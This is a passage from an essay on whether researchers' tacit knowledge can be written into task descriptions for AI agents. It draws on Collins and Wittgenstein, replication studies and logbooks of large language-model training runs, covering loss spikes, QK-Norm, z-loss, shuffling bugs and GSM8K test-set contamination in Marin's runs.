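The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi take a similar position. Their favourite example was a bread-making machine whose designers had studied how a baker kneads dough and reproduced the movement mechanically. Collins replies that they deal only with relational knowledge, the sort that a bit more effort would make explicit. The same reply applies to the economists. Incentives can change how much relational knowledge is written down, but no payment would produce a complete statement of what counts as acceptable bread.

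This rests on an argument that Collins takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. To follow the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street", a person has to know what "too close" means, how the distance changes with circumstances, and how to recognise those circumstances. Each further rule would need rules of its own. The same problem arises in arithmetic. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way, most people write 10, 12, 14, 16. But "adding a 2" could also mean writing the digit 2 at the end, which gives 82, 822, 8222, and in a playground the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?" Codebooks have this problem too. Kimble reports Paul Duguid's objection that a codebook must either be self-explanatory or depend on another codebook.

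Ryle had used a regress to argue that a player must already have some skill to use a maxim. Here the conclusion concerns the writer, who can never finish. "Roll back when the loss spikes" needs a definition of a spike, so the researcher writes one: roll back if the loss at step t satisfies

L(t) > μ + 5σ

where μ is the average loss over the previous 500 steps and σ is its standard deviation. A computer can apply this without understanding anything, and so the regress seems to stop. But someone still has to judge whether the rule suits the case. A fault in the order of the data, like the one that shifted Marin's training loss, could push the loss over the line while the model was healthy. The researcher can add "unless the data have changed", and must then define a change in the data that matters. Code ends the argument about how to apply the formula but not the argument about when to rely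 on it.

Thornton thinks that Collins has misread Wittgenstein, who did not believe that every explanation leaves a gap for hidden extra knowledge to fill. Wittgenstein's point was that a doubt may be possible without anyone actually having it. Drivers do not need a theory of interpretation to obey a stop sign. On this reading, the regress shows only that a reader could misunderstand any instruction, not that a particular reader will, and this seems the safer conclusion. The regress rules out a task description that would work for every possible reader, but a researcher only needs one that works for the agent doing the job. In Kimble's account, Cowan and colleagues similarly allow that what is codified for one person may be tacit for another and incomprehensible to a third.

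### What people notice when they repeat a study

People have to notice tacit knowledge before they can write it down, and attempts to repeat an experiment seem to be good at exposing it. *Replication after Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the sociology of the 1970s and 1980s describes psychologists today. Collins had contrasted two models of replication. In the algorithmic model, a scientist follows a published recipe, while in the enculturational model, the scientist joins a culture that determines, often implicitly, which features of an experiment matter. Under the second model, people try to make their tacit knowledge explicit only when something goes wrong or when they have to teach someone.

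Brenninkmeijer and colleagues followed 16 replication projects in psychology and neighbouring fields, all with grants from a Dutch programme that ran from 2017 to 2019. They interviewed the 16 leaders and about 20 other researchers, observed six projects that were still running, and analysed about 200 documents, including emails, protocols and draft papers. The earlier sociologists had reported that scientists copy an experiment closely only when they doubt its result. Some of the psychologists had such doubts, and one called the study he was replicating a typical weak study, with a small sample and flexible analyses. Others wanted a better estimate of an effect or a firmer basis for their own research.

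Brenninkmeijer and colleagues found that replication encourages and requires researchers to consider what counts as the same experiment and the same result, and what part skill, experience, judgement and feeling play in getting that result. They compare replicators to ethnographers of their own science. The comparison is apt because a person who repeats a study has to make decisions about details that the original team may never have seen as choices.

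This evidence is limited because these researchers were probably more reflective than most. They had applied for funding to replicate something, and the interviewers asked them about the replication process. Reflecting on a judgement is also easier than writing it down in a form that someone else can use. Still, handing a task to an agent gives a researcher a similar occasion to reflect. The researcher sees the agent attempt familiar work from a text, and each surprising choice may point to something the text left unstated.

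### Telling an omission from a limit of language

When an agent fails at a task and the researcher blames missing know-how, a laboratory can use a four-step test to find out whether writing that know-how down would have been enough.

1. Ask the researcher to state in a sentence or two what the agent needed to know. Give the amended description to several fresh copies of the agent and the original description to several others. If the copies with the extra sentences do clearly better, the original had an omission.
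2. If the researcher cannot state it, or the sentences do not help, collect past cases and ask several experienced people to judge them separately. If they disagree, there is no settled knowledge to write down yet.
3. If they agree, use half of the cases to write a rule, a set of marked examples or a measuring program. Give this to a competent outsider, and compare the outsider's judgements on the other half with those of the experts.
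4. If the judgements match, the knowledge can be written down, though perhaps at some cost. If every new case calls for another clause while the experts go on agreeing with one another, the writers have probably reached a limit of language for the time being.

The test uses new cases because anyone can write a rule that fits cases they have already seen. A regress of the kind Collins describes would appear only when the rule is applied to a case its writer had not seen. The test includes an outsider because the agent may be a poor reader. If a competent person succeeds with the text and the agent does not, the fault lies with the agent, though, as Ryle's weak chess player illustrates, it is easy to blame the maxims instead.

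A laboratory could test whether its researchers' judgement about harmless spikes can be written down. It could collect 40 old spikes, hide what happened next, and ask three researchers whether they would have let each run continue. If all three give the same answer on 36 of them, they share some knowledge. If an outsider with notes on 20 of the spikes then matches them on 17 of the other 20, most of that knowledge can be written down. If the researchers agree on only 15 of the 40, a task description could not remove their disagreement, and it would be better to tell the agent about it than to give it one researcher's opinion as a rule. The researchers could agree and still be wrong, so the laboratory should also compare their answers with what happened next in each run.

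If adding a sentence to the instructions makes the task succeed, the missing knowledge could be written down, but failing to find such a sentence may mean only that nobody has yet measured the right thing. Physicists who ran this test on the TEA laser before anyone suspected that the length of one wire, the top lead, mattered might well have concluded that the skill of building one couldn't be put into words. They would have been partly wrong, because a written instruction about the wire's length would have supplied some of what was missing.

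## What do researchers know when they read a loss curve?

The laser builders could see very little of what happened inside their machines, but people who train language models can record almost anything about a run. Several teams have published their records, some with the engineers' reasoning beside the plots. A reader can check what the engineers saw and what they guessed at each decision, and what somebody could have told them in advance.

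### Restarting OPT-175B

In 2022 Meta released a logbook along with OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model it had trained on 992 graphics processors. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes two months in which much of the work was keeping the machines running. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers swapped out more than 100 host machines. At each manual restart they used a procedure that an agent could follow as it stands: they paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint.

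The loss was harder to manage. At times it diverged, meaning it rose and did not come back down. The team found that the run recovered if they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, but they had to choose the checkpoint. Two other measurements helped. One was the size of the numbers coming out of the model's last layer, which shot up when the loss diverged. The other was the loss scale. OPT's software used 16-bit numbers, which round very small gradients to zero, so it multiplied the loss by this scale before computing the gradients. It cut the scale whenever a result overflowed, or grew too large to store, so a scale falling towards zero meant repeated overflows.

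The team picked restart points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's outputs shrank instead of growing without limit. Anyone can check the first condition in the log, but checking the second requires restarting from a checkpoint and watching the outputs.

They made other changes by trial and error. Early in training they cut the clipping ceiling from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They switched to the simplest optimiser, without running averages, and switched back when progress stalled. Resetting the loss scale rescued some divergences but not others. They had planned for the learning rate to rise over 2,000 steps and then fall in a straight line, but they changed the schedule several times during the run. Zhang and colleagues report which measurements moved together when the loss diverged, but not why it diverged.

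### When to wait out a spike

*Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, by Stas Bekman and Sam Foreman in ML Engineering, collects loss curves from several training runs and sorts their spikes into those that recover fast, those that recover slowly and those that never fully recover. Some of the curves come from BigScience, an open collaboration that trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022. Its engineers had earlier tried a 104-billion-parameter model, which kept diverging however many remedies they applied. A 13-billion-parameter trial had many spikes, some of them huge, and recovered quickly from all of them. BLOOM had one spike and recovered within 200 steps. In the 104-billion-parameter trials, the loss sometimes took about 2,000 steps to recover from a huge spike and training then continued normally, but more often the run didn't recover.

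These categories describe outcomes, so they are not much help to someone watching a spike in progress. That person has to decide whether to wait. Suppose the last good checkpoint is d steps back. Rolling back at once costs d steps. Waiting for w steps costs nothing if the run recovers, and d + w steps if it doesn't. If p is the probability of recovery, waiting is cheaper when

(1 − p) · (d + w) < d

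If the checkpoint is 200 steps back, waiting 200 steps for the loss to recover is worthwhile when recovery is more likely than not. Waiting 2,000 steps is worthwhile only if the probability of recovery, p, is above 91%. The calculation is crude, because a rollback may fail too, but it separates the decision into three parts. The software can supply d, the distance back to the checkpoint, and a laboratory can set w, the length of the wait, as policy. The experienced engineer estimates p from the shape of the curve and from memories of other curves.

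Bekman and Foreman write that people develop an intuition for reading loss curves by studying many runs. They also say that the explanations in their collection are more often than not educated guesses, and that by "understanding" a curve they mean recognising its pattern. In ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), they recommend public logbooks as one of the best ways to learn about instability. LLM360 also published saved copies (checkpoints) of its K2 model from two major spikes, each with a normal copy for comparison. *K2 Spike 2* explains that loss spikes are still poorly understood and that others may want to study them. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint may not prevent another spike. The K2 team restarted from checkpoint 160 to escape the first spike, and the second came at checkpoint 186.

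Some of BigScience's experience did become a formula. The 104-billion trials could not get past the first few thousand steps until the engineers noticed that their software's default spread for the random starting parameters, 0.02, was far too large for such a wide model. For BLOOM they used

σ = √(1 / (3N))

where N is the model's width. With N = 14,336 this gives about 0.0048, a quarter of the default. According to ML Engineering's *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, the formula came from an already published paper on a 530-billion-parameter model. So the knowledge was in print, and what the engineers lacked was a reason to doubt the default. They also changed the number format, cleaned the data and added a normalising layer before training BLOOM, which leaves the contribution of each change unknown. Contact between people mattered as well: Hugging Face's *The Technology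 Behind BLOOM Training* gives first place, among everything behind the model, to the people and companies who shared their expertise.

### Marin's decisions, one at a time

Marin's 32-billion-parameter run raised the same question in the summer of 2025. According to the Google Open Source Blog, one person kept the run going on most days, largely while working on other things. In a note published during the run, Marin was more open about what the team did not know than in the later retrospective.

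The team first decided to continue the run despite the spikes, and the plots gave some grounds for this. The loss came back down soon after each spike, it was well below what the team's earlier models had reached with the same amount of computing, and the loss on evaluation text was ahead of schedule. But the team was guessing that the spikes would remain harmless. The comparison with earlier models was also looser than it looked, according to the note, because the new run used different text and much larger batches. The people the team consulted disagreed so much that no written rule could have settled the matter.

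At about step 56,400 the team lowered the clipping ceiling to 0.2, guessing that large gradients were causing the spikes and not just occurring alongside the real cause. The spikes continued, which counts against that guess. Google's *How can optimization failures be debugged and mitigated?* gives a general rule for this setting, which is that the ideal ceiling is just above the typical gradient norm. No one could have specified 0.2 in advance, because the right value depends on the run, but any task description could have included an instruction to check the usual norm and set the ceiling by it.

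Next the team looked at the optimiser's updates. If the running average that scales each step lags behind the gradients, the update comes out too large. On the plots, jumps in the size of the updates always preceded jumps in the gradients. From about step 72,200 a filter therefore shortened any update u for which

‖u‖ > μ + 2σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the update size over the previous 128 steps. The rule borrowed from OLMo skipped such steps altogether. No theory dictates the 2 or the 128. The filter may have made the spikes milder, but the team accidentally switched it off for much of the stretch between steps 74,000 and 80,000, and the retrospective allows that this may have made the later trouble worse. That was an ordinary slip, and an agent comparing the settings with the plan at each restart could have caught it without any feel for curves.

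A later spike, which the note calls the "Bad Spike", was small and would have looked less alarming on a plot than many of the earlier ones. But the loss settled at a slightly higher level than before and stayed there. Everyone had told the team to worry about this kind of spike, so the warning sign was already in words, but for the cause the note has only "I dunno why".

Besides rebuilding the optimiser's internal state, the team tried skipping the offending step and replacing the optimiser with a newer one called Muon. Under Muon the loss looked excellent at first, partly as an artefact of the learning rate for part of the model still warming up to its full value. Later the loss began to climb. The team had given Muon a higher learning rate but kept the old schedule to avoid retuning everything, and said afterwards that they needed more time to tune Muon properly. Marin's retrospective still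 treats both the failed restart and the failed optimiser swap as evidence that the fault lay in the model's attention layers. The failure of a poorly tuned optimiser is weak evidence for that, and the next repair provided better evidence.

### Why QK-Norm might stop a spike

An attention layer combines information from different tokens. For each token it computes a query vector q and a key vector k, and it scores token j's relevance to token i by

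z(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score. Scores of 2 and 1 become weights of 73% and 27%. Multiply both scores by ten and the weights become 99.995% and 0.005%. If the queries and keys grow during training, then, each token ends up attending to a single other token, and a small change in the parameters can switch it abruptly to a different one.

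QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling every query and key before the comparison:

q̂ = g · q / √((q₁² + q₂² + … + q_d²) / d)

and likewise for k. The factor g is usually learned. With g = 1, every rescaled vector has length √d, so the product of two of them cannot exceed d and the score cannot exceed √d. In Marin's model d was 128, which puts the limit at about 11.3. Training can raise the limit by raising g, but longer queries and keys no longer have any effect.

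Adding QK-Norm at step 80,000 was risky because the parameters that the team kept had been adjusting to each other without any rescaling. The team brought the learning rate back up over 1,000 steps, reasoning that at worst the run would blow up and they would throw it away. The repair worked. The loss caught up after about 6.5 billion tokens according to the note, and about 10 billion according to the retrospective. The curve overshot before it settled, so even in hindsight the point of recovery is a matter of judgement, and the two accounts may have marked it differently.

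This repair was the easiest one to write down beforehand, and the OLMo team and Google DeepMind, among others, had done so. In the note, the Marin researchers say they had thought it a good idea but not a necessary one, "not for us". Smooth trials at 22 and 70 billion parameters had reassured them, and Meta seems to have trained far larger Llama 3 models without it. The Marin researchers still think the right settings might make it unnecessary. A task description could have included all of these facts without settling whether to use the repair.

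### From repair to default

More than a year before Marin's trouble, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind had shown how to look for this kind of weakness with little compute. In *Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities* (2024), they found that small models trained at high learning rates could reproduce problems that people had seen only in large ones. Without normalised queries and keys, models diverged once the learning rate passed a certain point, and that point was lower for larger models. With normalisation, a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a rate of 0.3, about a thousand times the lowest rate they tried.

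They also reduced a family of curves to one number, which they call learning-rate sensitivity:

S = average over η of [ min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ* ]

Here ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ* is the best final loss at any learning rate, and ℓ₀ is the loss of the untrained model, which caps how much a failed run can contribute to S. A robust model has a low S because it ends up near its best loss whatever the learning rate. Researchers can compute S without judging by eye whether a curve looks unstable.

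Their most impressive result was predicting that a larger model would diverge. They recorded the largest attention score in each run and found that every run in which it passed 10,000 had diverged. They then fitted a curve to the way this maximum grew with model size. The curve implied that, without normalisation, a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained one, and it diverged, with a maximum score close to the forecast. They used the same method to look for problems that others had not documented well, and found that gradients shrink as models grow. Eventually, the tiny constant that the standard optimiser uses to prevent division by zero is no longer negligible compared with the gradients, and it makes the updates too small.

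Marin's smooth trial at 70 billion parameters gave limited reassurance because it tested a larger model under roughly normal conditions. Wortsman and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate until training failed, which better tests how much margin a design has. It is uncertain whether their test would have revealed Marin's problem, because they studied slow divergence and explicitly excluded loss spikes. Growing attention scores could well have caused both slow divergence and spikes, but QK-Norm's success does not prove it.

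Wortsman and colleagues examined a second remedy, z-loss. The model gives every possible next token a score y, and softmax divides each e^y by the sum of them all, Z. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the scores from all drifting up or down together. Z-loss adds a small penalty, 0.0001 · (log Z)², which keeps Z near 1. The drift tends to cause trouble late in training. Marin's team had seen it in their 8-billion-parameter run and found that z-loss stopped the growth of the output layer, so they made z-loss a sensible default and used it from the start of the 32-billion run. They had also concluded from the smaller model that QK-Norm was unnecessary, which proved wrong for the larger one.

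By 2026 teams were combining these measures from the start. Arcee and Prime Intellect trained three Trinity models, the largest with 400 billion parameters, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that all three finished without a loss spike. The developers adopted QK-Norm because other laboratories had reported that attention scores grow faster with Muon, the optimiser they planned to use. They also used z-loss and, according to Arcee's *Trinity Large*, logged the maximum and mean output scores as an early warning.

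The spike-free curve does not show the trouble that came before it. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. In the first attempts to train it, the routing became unstable. The usual way to keep the experts equally busy is to nudge each one's priority up or down by a fixed amount at every step. Sirovatka and colleagues hypothesised that a fixed nudge could never settle, so they made it shrink as the load approached the average and smoothed it over time. This was one of several measures they took. The programme for a talk by Arcee's chief technology officer, in AI Council's *Technical Talks*, mentions "the six changes we shipped at once" when routing began to collapse.

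Making six changes at once is a reasonable way to save an expensive run, but it shows only that the six together were enough. Even if the changes are explicit enough for another team to copy exactly, that team still does not know which ones it can drop, much as the laser builders did not know how far they could depart from the electrode equations.

### Predicting the curve before the run

A team that predicts a run's final loss in advance can check the result against the prediction instead of judging afterwards whether the curve looked healthy. Marin began publishing such forecasts with its next generation of models. For its Delphi series, the team fitted a scaling law, a formula relating loss to the amount of computing, to a set of small runs. They then registered a prediction for a run with 25 billion parameters that would use 300 times as much computing as the runs behind the forecast.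 The final loss was within 0.2% of the prediction, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's notes on one of the smaller models.

In spring 2026 the team did the same for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. The registered loss was 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*), and the run did slightly better. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1% of the forecast. A 1% difference can still represent a good deal of computing, because the loss falls so slowly late in training.

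The largest test so far is a model with 535 billion parameters, which the team began training in August 2026. The team first trained four smaller versions, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, at about 1% of the cost of the full run. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, these small runs showed abnormal gradient norms, and the team added z-loss before starting the large one. The team knew this remedy from its earlier models, but it was apparently missing from the new design until a small run showed that it was needed. As Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced, the team also published a prediction of the finished model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text from many sources. About two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was going "almost boringly well" and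 following the predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November, nearly four weeks before the announced date.

Even the learning rate, once a matter of feel and mid-run correction, now had a formula. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives the rate for one of the run's two optimisers as

η = 0.0876 · T^(−0.346) · h^(−0.345) · √B

where T is the number of training tokens, h the model's width and B the number of tokens in a batch. For 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and batches of 46.1 million tokens, that comes to about 0.00076. The exponents come from fitting earlier runs, so the formula sums up what happened in them without explaining it. It also applies to this family of models. An engineer who changes the design has to decide whether it still holds, and Dial's account of the architecture includes judgement calls as well as experiments.

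A registered forecast helps most with the first decision that Marin faced in 2025. Anyone, including an agent, can measure a small lasting rise like the Bad Spike by computing the gap between the curve and the prediction. The forecast doesn't show what caused a gap or how to fix it.

### How far automatic diagnosis goes

Some training software now does part of the monitoring. Lightly's *Model Instability Debugging*, the manual for one such product, describes software that logs gradient norms automatically. On request, it also finds the part of the model where a number first overflowed and saves a bad step so that someone can replay it separately. The manual lists symptoms such as a sharp spike or a loss stuck at a high level, but it cautions that a high plateau can equally come from too low a learning rate or from faulty data. The user has to work out which is the cause. On the Trinity run,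 an alarm went off if no step finished within three minutes, which detects a stalled machine but not a problem in the model's training.

A written procedure can narrow down the causes. Google's guide recommends training at a range of learning rates, finding the best one, and then plotting the loss for rates just above it. If the loss goes up during those runs, instability is limiting the model, and fixing it will usually help. An agent with enough compute for the runs could follow this procedure without ever having seen a loss curve. Nobody has enough compute to do this for a model the size of BLOOM, so the procedure has to be run on smaller versions, which may behave differently.

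### Wordless skill or missing science?

When the engineers in these records explain a decision, they point to a number, such as a gradient norm or a loss scale, and the advice they received fits into a sentence. Very little of this resembles Polanyi's example of recognising a face. The engineers most often lacked knowledge of the cause, which the people they consulted did not have either. ML Engineering recounts that the team that trained Google's PaLM model saw dozens of spikes at irregular intervals and never found out why. The team got past the spikes by restarting from earlier checkpoints and skipping some of the data. The opposite verdicts on Marin's curve also suggest that no settled knowledge existed to put into words.

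The evidence is skewed towards that conclusion because a logbook contains only what someone managed to write. An engineer who felt uneasy about a curve and lowered the learning rate might record the new rate but not the unease. Estimating the chance of recovery from the look of a spike is the best candidate for a skill that engineers cannot fully describe. No one seems to have measured how good they are at it. If they predicted recoveries well but could not say how, part of their intuition would be tacit in Polanyi's sense. If they did no better than a simple rule based on the size of the spike, they would have less to pass on than their confidence suggests.

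Marin's worst mistake fits neither description, because the team could state the relevant knowledge but gave more weight to its own smooth runs. An agent that had only read the published reports might have added QK-Norm on the first day, even though lack of experience is usually considered an agent's weakness. It might equally have followed the Llama 3 example and left QK-Norm out.

Since then, default settings have made much of this work unnecessary. An engineer who starts with QK-Norm, z-loss and a fitted learning rate will less often have to judge whether a spike is harmless, and so will an agent that receives those settings in its files. The difficult decisions now concern newer parts of the design. When Trinity's routing began to collapse, the engineers had to choose their six changes without an earlier run of their own, of that size and design, for comparison.

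## What do researchers know about their data that goes unrecorded?

Much of what researchers know about their data concerns particular files: who downloaded them, which script cleaned them, and which machine still holds an old copy. These facts are easy to put into words, but nobody has much reason to publish them because they are of little use to another laboratory. QK-Norm and z-loss, by contrast, could become default settings because they do the same job in most large models. A researcher who knows such details about a file may not realise that they matter until a run goes wrong.

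The Marin team saw a small example of this in its earlier 8-billion-parameter run, where it tracked the loss on evaluation text from many sources. When the team doubled the length of the periods in which it lowered the learning rate, the loss fell on most sources but rose on several others, including posts from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. It rose because some of the evaluation texts ended with a space and the training texts did not, and the longer periods made the model less likely to predict one there. Someone who had only the curves might have concluded that the model was getting worse at informal language. Whoever prepared the files could have mentioned the spaces, but had no reason to think that anyone needed to know.

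### Test questions in a cached file

Two more serious faults appeared in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run after QK-Norm had stopped the spikes. The team had reached the cooldown, the final phase of training, in which they lower the learning rate and mix in better text. They started from the checkpoint at step 160,000 and trained for 32,000 steps on a mixture of 70% web text and 30% selected sources. The selected sources included a bundle of mathematics from Dolmino, a collection the OLMo 2 developers had put together.

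The resulting model did well on most tests but very badly on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. With the standard prompts of the LM Eval Harness, a widely used testing program, it scored 54.7%, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. With prompts in the OLMo developers' format, the result looked much more reasonable. A change of format should not matter that much, so the team investigated.

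The team found that the bundle included test.json, a file containing GSM8K test questions. They had already changed their preparation script to drop this file, but the run used an old copy of the dataset that was still on the cluster. The model had therefore trained on questions from the test used to evaluate it.

Researchers would normally expect a leak like this to raise the score. Marin attributes the drop to a difference in format between the leaked questions and the test. The harness writes each calculation twice, the second time inside special tags, but the model had learned the questions from leaked copies without tags. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because the model also did poorly on MATH, another benchmark, where the team had no reason to suspect a leak. According to *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), earlier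 studies had mostly used classification and multiple-choice tests, so it was unclear whether leaks have the same effect when a model has to write out its answer.

One sentence in a task description would have prevented the fault: "The cached maths bundle is older than the script that cleans it, so rebuild it first." To write it, someone had to connect three facts: the bundle contained test questions, the script now removed them, and the cached copy was older than that change. Whoever changed the script presumably knew the first two. An agent that read the script carefully might have wrongly concluded that the cached bundle was clean, because the script did now remove the test questions.

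A more general instruction would also have worked: before training, search the files that the run will actually read for the test questions of every benchmark you intend to report. An agent could follow this without having heard of test.json, but the search would find only close copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) warns that "softer" leaks, in which the training text contains the same problem in other words, are extremely hard to detect and may arise without any copying. *soft contamination*, a version of the paper on a co-author's website, gives an example from Dolmino. One exercise in a benchmark of short programming exercises is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and Dolmino contains a differently written solution to the same exercise.

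### A shuffle that kept neighbours together

The other fault caused the shift in the training loss near step 190,000. The team normally saw such a shift after changing the data mixture, but this time they had not changed it. They had already begun to wonder about their shuffling method, and the curve made them more confident that it was the cause.

Each batch should resemble a random sample of the whole dataset. If it contains mostly one kind of text, its gradient pushes the model towards that kind. Storing a random order for a huge dataset takes a large table, so Marin's software calculated the order from a formula:

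p(x) = (a · x + b) mod N

Here x is a position in the training order, p(x) is the item to read at that position, and N is the number of items. As long as a and N have no common factor, every item comes up exactly once. The formula takes little compute and needs no storage, but items read one after another are always a apart in the dataset. If N is 1,000,000 and a is 7, a batch of 8,192 items comes from a stretch of about 57,000, less than 6% of the dataset. If the files are sorted by subject, the whole batch may be about one subject, and the subject changes as training moves through the files. A value of a just below N has the same effect, except that training moves backward through the files.

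The software partly protected against this by drawing from each source separately and keeping their proportions fixed. That had been enough in the past, but it did nothing about the order within a source.

Marin replaced the formula with a Feistel network, a method of scrambling numbers. It splits the binary form of x into a left half L and a right half R, and repeats this step several times:

(L, R) → (R, L ⊕ F(R, k))

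F scrambles R using a key k that changes each round, and ⊕ flips the bits of L wherever F outputs a 1. Each round preserves R, so one can always recompute F and recover L. No two items can therefore land in the same place, and each still appears exactly once, but neighbours are scattered.

The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with the new shuffle and a different mathematics dataset. The shift did not return, and the evaluation losses improved. GSM8K rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, and HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 29.3% to 42.7%. Because the team changed the shuffle and the data together, and added more Python code partway through, no one can tell from these scores how much each change contributed. The abandoned cooldown had used 1.07 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the number used to train the finished model.

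Anyone could have read the shuffling formula in the code, but a useful task description would have added that some files were not shuffled on disk and that the chosen value of a could leave neighbouring items close together. Neither fact is alarming on its own, and the team was so small that few people could have connected them.

### Batches that cause trouble only once

Someone could have found both of Marin's faults by inspecting the files and the code, but inspection would not have explained the loss spikes in PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the engineers got past a spike by going back about 100 steps and skipping roughly 200 to 500 batches. The spike did not return, even when they later fed the skipped batches to the model.

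Whether a batch causes a spike therefore depends on the batch, the model's parameters at that step and the running averages in the optimiser. The same batch would be harmless at almost any other point in training. A warning that specified the model and the step might be true, but it would not help anyone training another model. No one writing a description of the dataset could have given this warning, however much they knew about the text.

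Molybog and colleagues propose that the state matters because Adam, the standard optimiser, can enter a state in which its updates are large but almost unrelated to the direction that would lower the loss. They trained four models with between 7 and 546 billion parameters, and only the two largest were unstable.

Unlike the warning, the remedy is easy to write down, and programmers have built versions of it into software. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the Ling family of Chinese models, describes a program that skips the update when it detects a spike and puts the text back at random into later batches. Reusing the text makes sense only if it is usually harmless.

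Some text carries a higher risk of causing training spikes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that batches at which spikes occurred often contained long runs of repeated phrases. But the same run could cause a spike in a larger model and not in a smaller one, or in one ordering of the data and not after a reshuffle. The OLMo developers removed every document in which a span of up to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times, which made spikes less frequent but did not eliminate them. A dataset description could usefully include this kind of statistical warning.

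Skipping batches does not always prevent further loss spikes. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) provoked spikes in small models by raising the learning rate. Skipping the batches that triggered them and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next spike. In five matched pairs of runs, adding adjustable scale factors to the model's normalising layers greatly reduced the spikes without changing the data.

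Engineers must also decide how far to go back. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models on a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes a difficult case. Near step 199,555 of the largest run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team's monitoring program resumed training from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. An engineer then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the point without a spike. If the replay used the same batches in the same order, as replays normally do, this is further evidence that the spikes depended on the model's state.

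About a thousand steps later the run got stuck again, and the program resumed more than forty times from one checkpoint before a rollback of about 500 steps got it going again. The team chose not to limit these attempts because engineers can see from repeated failures that a checkpoint needs attention. The program handles routine restarts, but the engineer still chooses how far to roll back. PaLM's figure of 100 steps, which was combined with skipping batches, would have been a poor guide here.

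### Asking people how they work with data

Most interview studies of data work are small and predate the current practice of delegating to agents. *The Grind for Good Data* (2022) reports interviews with 19 practitioners from 13 organisations about how they build datasets and what gets in their way. The researchers also asked them to lay out a pipeline for constructing a dataset, an exercise that can bring up steps a general question would miss. Some participants came from the researchers' own networks. The participants' projects included translation and reading medical documents, which may have little in common with preparing trillions of tokens of web text.

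*Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices* (2024) compares interviews with published articles. Exploratory data analysis, or looking through the data before modelling it, came up consistently in the interviews but was underrepresented in the articles. The articles were better at recording definite choices, such as the type of model and how researchers split their data. Researchers may learn about their data by looking at it and then leave out what they saw. The study offers another explanation, that researchers know they should explore their data but do not yet do it consistently. In either case, an agent that learned from the articles would miss the practice.

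Interviews collect only what people can say when asked. *Right the docs* (2023), an interview study of how people document voice datasets, used a small, deliberately chosen sample and covered only public datasets. It reports that transcription removed facial expressions and body language. A larger problem for delegation is that an interviewer would probably not have learned about Marin's cached file before the GSM8K result, because nobody yet had a reason to mention it.

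### What dataset documentation can cover

The usual remedy is a document that accompanies a dataset and lists its sources, size, filters and known problems. The OLMo developers' account of Dolmino is a careful example. They give the number of tokens from each source and disclose in a footnote that they used 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions while improving their mathematics data, and kept the other 1,119 for the final evaluation. They list the GSM8K portion of Dolmino as "Train split". That may well accurately describe what they trained on, but it would have given Marin no reason to look for test questions in its own copy.

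*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that developers often publish test results without reporting how much of the test was in the training data, and urges them to publish that figure or release the data. For Marin, the figure would have been useful only if the team had calculated it from the cached files, because a calculation from the cleaned dataset would have been falsely reassuring.

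Documentation is also a poor guide to how data will affect a model. In short trials for its 8-billion-parameter model, Marin found that adding more "high-quality" text, such as research papers and Wikipedia, did not improve performance on tasks. The team believes such text contains too few multiple-choice questions and similar formats, which are more common on the wider web. Results improved when they also added FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. Hugging Face tried published advice to make code 25% of the training mixture, but saw clear losses on English benchmarks and cut the share to 10%. Its team concluded that these trade-offs depend on the model and are hard to predict, so trial runs are essential.

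Releasing the data itself avoids some of these problems, because an agent can then search the files instead of relying on a description. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data with the programs that produced it, and says that open releases disclose such programs less often than any other part of model development. But each laboratory that downloads the data will filter, copy and cache it, and the original documentation cannot cover these later steps.

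Software could record part of this history without anyone having to remember it. A program could store the version of the preparation script with each cached dataset and block the use of that dataset once the script has changed. That would have stopped Marin from training on the old maths bundle, but it would not have caught the unshuffled files or the spaces at the ends of texts, because those cached files could have been up to date.

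## How do agents fare when the task description leaves something out?

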